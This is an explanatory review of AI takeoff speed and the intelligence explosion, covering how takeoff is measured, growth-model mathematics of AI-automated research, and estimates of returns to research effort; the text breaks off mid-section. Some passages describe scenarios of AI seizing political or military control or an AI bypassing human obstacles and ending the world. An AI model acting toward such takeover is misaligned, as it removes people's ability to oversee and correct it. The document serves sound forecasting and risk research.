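# AI takeoff speed and the intelligence explosion: effects on capability jumps, economic growth and concentration

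## What is AI takeoff, and how is its speed measured?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people at intellectual work to AI that far surpasses them. Most discussions of it draw on a mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, in which a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the speed of the transition a standard question. Answers range from days to centuries, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they use "fast" and "slow" to describe different quantities.

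*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021) starts the transition at *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do. A thousand specialised programs would count if they could do this collectively. The paper comes from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which built a computer model of the main disputes over AI risk. The project's members preferred "HLMI" to "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level" AI because many readers take those phrases to imply a theory of what intelligence is. Information processing includes parts of manual jobs. In an example from Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a modelling study of the transition, a plumber is processing information while looking at a leak, listening to the pipe and deciding what to do next, but not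 while turning the wrench.

Davidson also explains why speed matters in practice. A faster takeoff leaves less time to act after the first clear evidence of danger. Safety researchers have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and the technology has less time to spread beyond whoever builds it first.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Several measures of takeoff use the *doubling time*, which is how long a quantity takes to double. At a steady annual growth rate g, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). World output growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9 percent a year, in four years about 19 percent, and in one year 100 percent.

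Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Starting both at 24 years, and letting the hyperbolic case halve its doubling time at each step, gives:

- Exponential: 24, 24, 24, 24, 24, 24 years
- Hyperbolic: 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 years

Six doublings multiply output by 64 in either case, but they take 144 years in the exponential economy and a little over 47 in the hyperbolic one. However many further doublings are added to the hyperbolic case, the total never passes 48 years. If output Y grows according to dY/dt = aY^(1+b), then b = 0 gives exponential growth, and any b above zero makes each doubling take 1/2^b times as long as the one before (b = 1 is the halving case above). Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, so output reaches infinity at a definite date, and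 the growth is called singular. Physical limits such as the speed of light would prevent any real economy from getting there, so in practice the equation describes growth that keeps speeding up until something outside the equation stops it.

### Clocks, output and tasks

Bostrom measured takeoff speed by how long a system takes to go from roughly human level to far exceeding the combined intellectual powers of humanity. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, he classed a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Most forecasts that people now call "fast" would be moderate on this scale.

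Clock time is easy to understand, but critics have raised two objections to it as a measure of takeoff speed. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a 2020 catalogue of the term's rival meanings, records the complaint that clock time doesn't measure how much safety work fits into the interval, which is what matters. The researcher Tobias Baumann objected to the endpoints, because AI will probably surpass people in some domains long before others, so there may be no moment when it reaches "human level". He proposed tracking the share of world economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out, and how quickly that share rises.

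In a 2018 essay, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead defined takeoff speed entirely by economic output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) Otherwise, if a one-year doubling occurs, the takeoff is fast. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include four years of growth averaging 19 percent a year, several times the fastest rate in living memory, before annual growth reaches 100 percent. Barnett points out that these definitions leave open a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which world output never doubles in a single year, whatever AI can do.

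AI Impacts, a research group, checked the test against estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and found two apparent failures. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without an earlier doubling that took 4,000 years or less, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The estimates for those millennia are too thin for either case to be strong evidence. Davidson turned the pass-or-fail test into a sliding scale by dividing each doubling time by the next. For example, doubling times of 24, 8, 2 and 1 years give ratios of 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2 throughout. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly under 2, but gave more than a 20 percent chance to a ratio above 8.

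Davidson's preferred measure, though, is about what AI can do: the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Three conventions give the percentages a meaning:

- Each task's weight is the money people earned doing it in 2020, as a share of all earnings.
- AI can "readily" do a task if adapting the workflow would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year.
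- There must be enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace all the people who do the task.

The last condition matters because a brilliant system that is too expensive to copy automates very little. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson's model with these conventions gives about three years from 20 to 100 percent, and significantly superhuman AI within another year. That is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's classification.

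Nobody can directly observe the percentage of tasks that AI could automate, as Davidson concedes, and newer work tends to use milestones that a laboratory would recognise on reaching them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) measures the period from an "Automated Coder", a model that automates machine-learning engineering, to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. It uses a figure of 18 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a laboratory going at full speed, with half its computing power in capability research and 5 percent in safety. This period differs from the one Davidson puts at three years, since an Automated Coder may appear well after AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks.

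Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, prefers to measure takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI had automated all their intellectual work. In what Cotra calls the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology barely moves, then delivers centuries of engineering progress within months, weeks or even days. In the slow view, AI has to automate factories and chip-making too before the feedback loop gets going, so the outside world sees signs earlier and the whole change takes years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics about AI risk think automated science would speed progress up modestly or merely keep it from stalling. These sceptics can expect human-level AI within five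 years and still disagree with almost everything else in the debate.

### Does economic output move too late?

Davidson separates *capabilities takeoff*, the speed at which AI itself improves, from *impact takeoff*, the speed at which its effects on the world grow. Impact can grow more slowly or more quickly than capabilities. Regulation and safety worries might keep a very capable AI out of the economy for decades. Or organisations might adopt better systems faster than they adopted weaker ones, so that impact catches up quickly.

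Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, used this gap to argue that Christiano had picked the wrong measure. The essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* centres on a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI can bring both faster growth and the point of no return, but Kokotajlo sees little reason for them to arrive at the same time. Accelerating a whole economy means designing products, building factories and beating established firms, while taking political or military control might need far less. A single system costing a million dollars a day to run could be too expensive to replace ordinary workers but still worth the price to a political faction. Rival powers might also hoard their best AI, so that it never reaches the market.

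Kokotajlo added a historical case. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output took off only with the Industrial Revolution. A commenter on the essay replied that Britain's population had grown by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700, both very fast by the standards of earlier history. By those figures, growth in the conquering countries had already sped up during the conquests. Kokotajlo granted that the case supported the argument less than it had seemed to, but still defended the general point.

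The broader reply is that output tracks real effects. Davidson uses GDP because it correlates with military power, technological progress and a civilisation's total productive capacity, and because few things other than advanced AI could make it accelerate sharply. These reasons support using GDP as a record of how far AI has changed the world much more strongly than they support using it as a warning. Davidson's report also describes economic measures as lagging indicators and puts the emphasis on capability. In its growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed.

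Output can also look sudden when nothing underneath it is. In a written debate in 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over this (Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of a very fast takeoff), and Christiano described total output as a sum of two parts, of which the AI part grows faster. A worked example shows how much follows from that. Let human output start at 100 and grow by 3 percent a year, let AI output start at 0.1, and add the two. Total output then grows, year by year, by these percentages:

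- AI output triples every year: 3, 4, 5, 8, 16, 37, 78, 129
- AI output grows tenfold every year: 4, 12, 80, 432

AI output grows exponentially in both cases, staying too small to notice for years before it becomes most of the economy. The tripling case narrowly passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. The tenfold case clearly fails it, because total output rises by only about a quarter in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. The dividing line in this example is slightly above a tripling per year. Adding AI output to human output assumes that AI work can substitute for human work. Where the two kinds of work depend on each other, AI makes the people working with it more productive, so total output starts to rise earlier.

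Thresholds in usefulness have a similar effect. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of a language model whose accuracy on some test rises from 99 to 99.9 percent after an increase in computing power. This improvement doesn't break a trend, but if the better model can plan over a year when its predecessor could plan over only a day, it may be able to run a company, which would make it much more economically valuable.

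Yudkowsky expects an extreme gap between AI capability and economic output. He argues that world GDP tends to stay on trend because approvals, regulations and habits limit it more than technology does. If AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, patients get it no sooner. He therefore expects growth to remain near its usual rate until an AI powerful enough to bypass these obstacles abruptly ends the world. Christiano's test would correctly classify this as a fast takeoff, but no one would survive to see the result. Christiano expects AI to double the productivity of the whole field of AI research well before it becomes that powerful, with the next doubling perhaps six months later and the one after that three months later.

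### Measuring capability directly

If output responds late to AI progress, an alternative is to chart capability itself. Yudkowsky doubted in the same debate that anyone could say what belongs on the vertical axis of such a chart. Christiano suggested the computing power needed to do a fixed task, and how fast it falls. The inverse of that computing power is *algorithmic efficiency*, which much of the research into feedback loops relies on. Two other measures are now widely used.

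The research group Epoch AI developed the Epoch Capabilities Index and described its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Because individual tests of AI soon become too easy to tell new models apart, the index combines 41 of them into one scale. It uses results from models that took several tests to estimate how hard each test is, and models score higher the better they do on the harder ones. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other. A faster rise in scores over time would be a sign of acceleration, which the method was partly designed to detect.

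The evaluation group METR measures the *time horizon* of AI models. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50 percent time horizon is the human task length at which the curve predicts that the model succeeds half the time. When the Epoch index came out, five points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A straight line on a chart of the index can therefore be an exponential curve on a chart of the time horizon, so the shape of either line alone is not enough to tell whether AI progress is accelerating.

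Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long. METR (2026) also cautions that a very long horizon does not mean an AI can replace a person on a project of that length, because its tasks are self-contained and most long human projects involve other people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

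### What counts as an intelligence explosion

The phrase "intelligence explosion" has at least three meanings in the literature. Survey researchers have used it to mean that AI reaches a certain level of ability within a set time. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked AI experts how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence. The question did not specify a cause, so the outcome would count whether it came from AI improving AI or from a large new stock of chips.

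*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, defines an intelligence explosion as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) speeding up the development of AI software or hardware so much that capability grows roughly hyperbolically over a wide range. This growth need not begin as soon as HLMI arrives. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) doesn't require hyperbolic growth, only that feedback loops driven by AI produce explosive growth in frontier capabilities, at least for a while. Carlsmith distinguishes this from *recursive self-improvement*, in which one particular system repeatedly improves itself. Thousands of AI systems and people could produce an explosion by improving one another's work, and a single system's efforts to improve itself could peter out without producing one.

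In its review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a looser definition that has become common, in which AI automates much of AI research and compresses years of progress into months or weeks. This could happen inside AI companies before outsiders saw much of it. From here on, *intelligence explosion* means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Sudden advances with other causes do not count, and the acceleration need not be hyperbolic or last long. A *software intelligence explosion* is one driven only by better algorithms, data and code, with a fixed stock of chips.

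### Four questions and four views

Because an intelligence explosion is defined by its cause, we can ask separately what would accompany it. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* divides takeoff into four questions. Will there be an intelligence explosion? Will capability jump far above its earlier trend around the arrival of HLMI, for reasons other than self-improvement? How fast will the world economy grow once HLMI has matured? Will HLMI be distributed among many comparably powerful systems or concentrated in a few? The project's members answered these questions on behalf of three well-known participants in the debate and a generic sceptic. The third participant, Robin Hanson, is an economist who debated takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008.

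| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant doublings on the way | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Output doubles every few weeks to months | Output doubles over years or longer |
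| HLMI distributed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers affect one another in the project's model. If there is an explosion, economic growth also becomes roughly hyperbolic. If there is none, the economy settles at a new steady growth rate, which the modellers estimate from the speed-ups that came with farming and industry. Those precedents alone would suggest a doubling time of days to weeks, which the modellers then adjust for how hard further gains in intelligence turn out to be. A discontinuity makes concentration highly likely, since one project would presumably get there first. Faster growth also makes concentration more likely, but indirectly, by making it harder for laggards to catch up and giving leaders more reason to keep secrets. Progress could still accelerate for everyone at once, with nobody pulling away.

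The project's members point out two questionable assumptions in the model. The first is that intelligence, capability and economic usefulness are one quantity, although no such single scale exists. The second is that AI progress carries over into growth more or less directly, although slow politics, regulation and sectors that resist automation could lengthen the doubling times considerably. The problem is visible in Yudkowsky's column, where growth turns hyperbolic, although in the debate with Christiano he expected ordinary growth right up to the end. These descriptions are compatible only if an AI's conversion of the solar system into its own projects counts as economic output.

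Even so, the table shows that these outcomes can occur separately. Christiano's column has an explosion without discontinuity or concentration, while Hanson's has an economy that doubles every few weeks or months without an explosion. Hanson had in mind software copies of human brains, which would multiply the workforce without any one project pulling ahead of the rest. So very rapid growth requires neither a jump in capability nor a dominant developer. Carlsmith likewise says that capability can rise quickly in a takeoff that is continuous, spread over many actors, and driven by something other than AI improving AI.

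The four columns omit other combinations that are equally coherent. They show concentration only alongside a discontinuity, but the project's own account allows for concentration under perfectly steady progress if building HLMI costs so much up front that only a few can afford to try. A jump in capability could also leave economic growth unchanged for as long as regulators or developers kept the new systems out of the economy.

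## When does AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good argued that this would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

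Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. They imply a chain of machines, each better than its designer, but not how much better each one is or how long it takes to design. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third 5 percent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 percent better than the third, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, yet none is ever 22 percent better than the first. Or the gains might stay the same size while each takes longer to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good's "unquestionably", arguing that ideas may become harder to find or some other input to research may become a bottleneck.

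A premise that the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis" would fill the gap. The thesis, a quantitative claim that could be false, is that an increase in the designers' intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses "returns on cognitive reinvestment" to mean how much more thinking ability an AI gains by putting its present ability into more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. A nuclear pile has a similar number, k, which is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. Yudkowsky used k as a metaphor to sort opinions about AI into "fizzle", "combustion" and "explosion".

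The case for a fizzle is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so ability grows with the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that does 1,000 units of work gains about 6.91 units of ability, and adding those to the next round of work raises the gain only to 6.915. The evidence for combustion is that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while clever people reinvested their discoveries. On this view, there's no particular reason to expect AIs doing research to do better.

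Yudkowsky argued that AI would cause an intelligence explosion because it could use its discoveries to enlarge its own brain, speed up its neurons and rewrite its algorithms, which humans have never been able to do. He also argued that evolution doesn't seem to have faced logarithmic returns, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this comparison is extremely simplified, and natural selection is also a poor model of a research laboratory.

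A better argument in the same paper is that the past trend in chip speeds gives little guidance if the people improving chips are replaced by thinkers that run on chips. Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart of computer speeds kept to the same yearly pace even after a cheap computer had the power of a billion human brains. Chips improve because engineers work on them, and the pace depends on how hard the next improvement is and how much thinking goes into it each year. So a useful model has to treat difficulty and effort separately.

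### The standard model

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, illustrates the balance between research effort and difficulty with an imaginary field in which all progress comes from writing papers. A fixed stock of chips first runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

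If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

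The equation that generalises this comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe technology as a whole. Economists call the approach *semi-endogenous growth*. Applied to AI, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. As an example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On that measure A rose 700-fold. The equation for its growth is:

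dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive it is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they get in each other's way or discover the same things. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. To see its effect, divide both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

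growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With β = 0.4 and a constant workforce, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 24 percent. Any β above zero makes progress slow down unless the workforce grows. Jones explained steady technological growth by the growing number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that this fits industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research. If the workforce grows exponentially, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. This ratio is the *returns to research effort*, r. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5, so efficiency doubles one and a half times for each doubling of research effort.

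Forethought defends the general form of the relationship by arguing that people find the easier ideas first and that each idea improves software by some percentage. In many industries, including shipbuilding, aerospace and solar panels, costs also fall in a regular pattern as cumulative production grows. But those costs fall partly through practice on the production line, so they are indirect evidence that AI research follows a similar pattern.

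Now let AI do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it:

L = C · A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If the stock of chips, and so C, stays fixed, a doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers, which speeds progress up by a factor of 2^λ. It also uses up easy ideas, which slows progress down by a factor of 2^β. Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. In this model r has the same role as k in the nuclear pile, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the labour, which in turn supports r further doublings of efficiency.

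The notation varies between papers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), uses r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. Like the ratio λ/β, this exponent rises above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but the two values can otherwise differ. For instance, when λ/β is 1.5, the exponent could be 1.2.

Cunningham and colleagues give a version of the condition that also applies when AI has automated only part of research. It adds two elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. The first is the direct effect of A on further progress, which is 1−β in Jones's equation. The second is the effect through AI's contribution to research, which is λ when AI does all the work and less when people still do some of it. If the sum exceeds 1, the result is *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress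 keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Feedback loops through chip-making and the wider economy would add further terms.

### Two worked cases

In the fully automated model, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In both cases below, the first doubling takes 12 months and the amount of duplicated effort is the same. The cases differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find.

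| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r = λ/β | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Ord's exponent, 1+λ−β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Change in doubling time at each step | About 13 percent shorter | About 15 percent longer |
| First six doubling times, in months | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9, 6.0 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2, 20.9, 24.0 |
| Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) | About 70 months | About 242 months |
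| Long run | Infinitely many doublings within about 93 months | A grows without limit, but ever more slowly in percentage terms |

In the first case, efficiency takes almost six years to increase a thousandfold, and in the model every remaining doubling happens within the next two years. In the second case, A grows as the fifth power of time. It never stops growing, and it still rises 32-fold in about the first seven years.

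The value of r determines whether doublings get shorter or longer, but not how quickly. Duplicated effort makes the change more gradual in either direction. Forethought leaves it out, which amounts to setting λ = 1. With r = 1.5, each doubling would then take 21 percent less time than the last, compared with 13 percent in the table, and with r = 0.75 it would take 26 percent longer.

Software progress that keeps slowing down can still be very fast if it starts fast. Forethought calculates that with r = 0.7, if the first doubling took one month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold within a year.

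Near the threshold, a tiny change in β has an enormous effect on long-run growth but little effect in the short run. If λ is 0.6, efficiency becomes infinite after about 145 years when β is 0.59, but never does when β is 0.61. Ten doublings take 116 months in the first case and 124 in the second, a difference that would be very hard to detect in data as noisy as that from AI research. Forethought's own best guess for r with fixed chips is roughly 0.5 to 2, a range that includes the threshold.

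### When the loop runs in steps

In a differential equation, every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to design a better model, train it and put it to work before that model can improve anything. Ord calls the time one full cycle takes the *generation time*, and argues that it determines whether growth can be singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date.

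If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity at time 1. If the improvements instead arrive in steps, one per unit of time, and each step adds A² to A, the first six values of A are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A is only 2 at time 1, when the continuous version reaches infinity. Because each step adds a finite amount, A remains finite after any finite number of steps.

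Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many turns of the loop in a finite time. Ord's *singularity theorem* says that it occurs exactly when two conditions both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, however many turns there are.
- A eventually passes every finite level as the number of turns increases.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the turns last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies A by 2^A. If instead the nth turn lasts 1/n^1.01, infinitely many turns fit into about 101 units of time, and a singularity occurs even if the nth turn adds only 1/n to A. Singular growth therefore depends mainly on how fast the turns shorten, and hardly at all on the size of the improvements.

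A much older example does meet both conditions. Ord gives a simplified version of it, derived from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985). Researchers who are themselves programs take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings have occurred by the end of the fourth year.

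In Solomonoff's own version, a fixed yearly budget buys AI researchers. The price of computing initially halves every four years, and its rate of decline is proportional to the size of the combined human and AI research community. If one year's budget initially buys a tenth of the capacity of the human computer-science community, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. Ten times the budget shortens this to 4.6 years, and a tenth of the budget extends it to 21.5. In Jones's terms, Solomonoff made the very generous assumptions that researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1) and ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). He took the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down, and predicted a growth factor of at least 100 over the 11 years.

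Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. A loop that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If the generation time stays fixed but the factor by which each loop multiplies A grows without limit, the doubling time shrinks towards zero. Growth is then faster than exponential, but A never becomes infinite in a finite time.

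The first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the difference can matter. Yudkowsky gives its k as 1.0006, so the reaction took more than a thousand neutron generations to double. It doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late, which lengthened the average generation. With the same k but without relying on late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

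Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines, and some take months, such as improving how laboratories train large models. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but the gains would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same.

Such a floor changes the first worked case. After ten doublings and about 70 months, the next doubling is due in three months, and the smooth equation fits infinitely many more doublings into the remaining 23 months. If one turn of the loop can't take less than three months, at most seven turns fit into that time. If each turn then multiplies A by a constant factor, growth settles into a steady exponential, much faster than the one people could sustain. Ord considers it plausible that ordinary exponential growth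 will be followed by a stretch of acceleration while automation shortens the loop, then a faster exponential, and eventually a plateau.

The time it takes to train a new model could set a floor on how long each round of improvement takes. Forethought replies that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson estimates that progress would still accelerate, but that retraining would make the explosion last about three times as long as it otherwise would if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days.

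These results are compatible with Ord's. A process can accelerate through many doublings before it nears a floor, and a year in which AI makes a decade of progress would be an intelligence explosion whether or not the curve has a vertical asymptote. Ord agrees that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. But the theorem shows that rising growth rates aren't evidence of singular growth. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on, it would never reach infinity.

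It also limits what anyone could learn from an r above 1. Whether growth is singular depends on how the loop behaves as capability keeps rising, and a measurement covers only the progress laboratories have already made. Ord suggests that regulators might require frontier developers to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop is getting shorter.

### Efficiency and intelligence

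Computing power has natural units, so it makes sense to say that efficiency has doubled, but there is no agreement on what it would mean for intelligence to double. Some researchers would measure intelligence by the range of tasks a system can do, and others by how efficiently it learns new ones. Even people who agree on which of two systems is more intelligent may have no grounds for saying it is twice as intelligent.

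Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and by that measure they have improved roughly exponentially. It's unclear which description is right, and measures of AI in general have the same problem.

Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a quantity passes every finite level by some date, its logarithm does too by the same date. But this holds only between measures that go to infinity together, and Ord warns that some popular ones don't. A system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 percent. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, could likewise go to infinity because a model had become perfect at one kind of computer work, even if it still learned slowly or lacked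 creativity.

The standard model avoids these problems by leaving intelligence out. Its AI researchers become cheaper to run, and so more numerous, but never more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that would help more. Yudkowsky had similarly criticised economic models that only multiply the number of minds, since no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output. Solomonoff also wrote, in an afterthought, that one mind with the combined knowledge of two experts is worth more than two experts working side by side.

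### What else the equations leave out

The step L = C·A also rests on an assumption that could make the model too optimistic. A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper that takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, objected to assuming that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power and that they can replace human researchers in the equations. The objection is reasonable because most data on algorithmic efficiency are about the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Forethought acknowledges this mismatch.

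If labour rises only as A^γ, with γ below 1, the condition for acceleration changes from λ > β to γλ > β. In the first worked case, growth slows instead of accelerating if γ is below two-thirds.

AI research also takes a great deal of computing power to test ideas, and with a fixed stock of chips, a growing number of AI researchers has to share it. If thinking can't replace experiments, each additional researcher contributes less than the last, so λ falls as the number of researchers grows. In the first worked case, progress would stop accelerating once λ dropped to 0.4.

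Forethought points out that better algorithms also let experiments use less compute, and that capable researchers would design experiments better and stop the useless ones early. These are good reasons to expect more results per chip, but they don't show that results would keep pace with a workforce that doubles repeatedly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that elasticities need not be constant, so acceleration that is self-sustaining at one time can end later when some input runs short.

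Training data could be such an input. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concedes that today's methods mostly draw on the quality of existing human work. To go beyond human level, AI would have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, partly because AI can already generate data of superhuman quality through trial and error in some domains. Trial and error works best where a program can check the answers, and Ord cautions that performance may level off where it can't.

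Finally, if λ and β stay constant, efficiency in the equations grows forever, even in a fizzle. In reality, there must be some limit to what software can do on a fixed stock of chips, and r has to fall to zero by the time AI reaches it. Forethought sees no good reason for that limit to be just above human level, since humans are only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. But AI might stall well before any such limit. Ord mentions that the best possible neural network could fall far short of the best possible use of the same chips, and that the first AI in the chain may have flaws its successors can't get past. So even if the equations correctly describe how an explosion begins, they don't predict the level at which it would end.

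## Do measured returns to AI research pass the threshold?

Most published estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are somewhat above 1, the threshold for fully automated AI research to accelerate, but their margins of error extend well below 1. Nearly all the data also come from years when laboratories were adding chips quickly, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to rely on existing chips.

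### Two growth rates

In the standard model, if research effort grows exponentially, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows r times as fast, so r can be estimated from the two growth rates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects figures for both. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8.4 months. OpenAI's staff has doubled about every 9.8 months since late 2022. On these figures, efficiency doubles about 1.2 times for each doubling of staff, so r is about 1.2.

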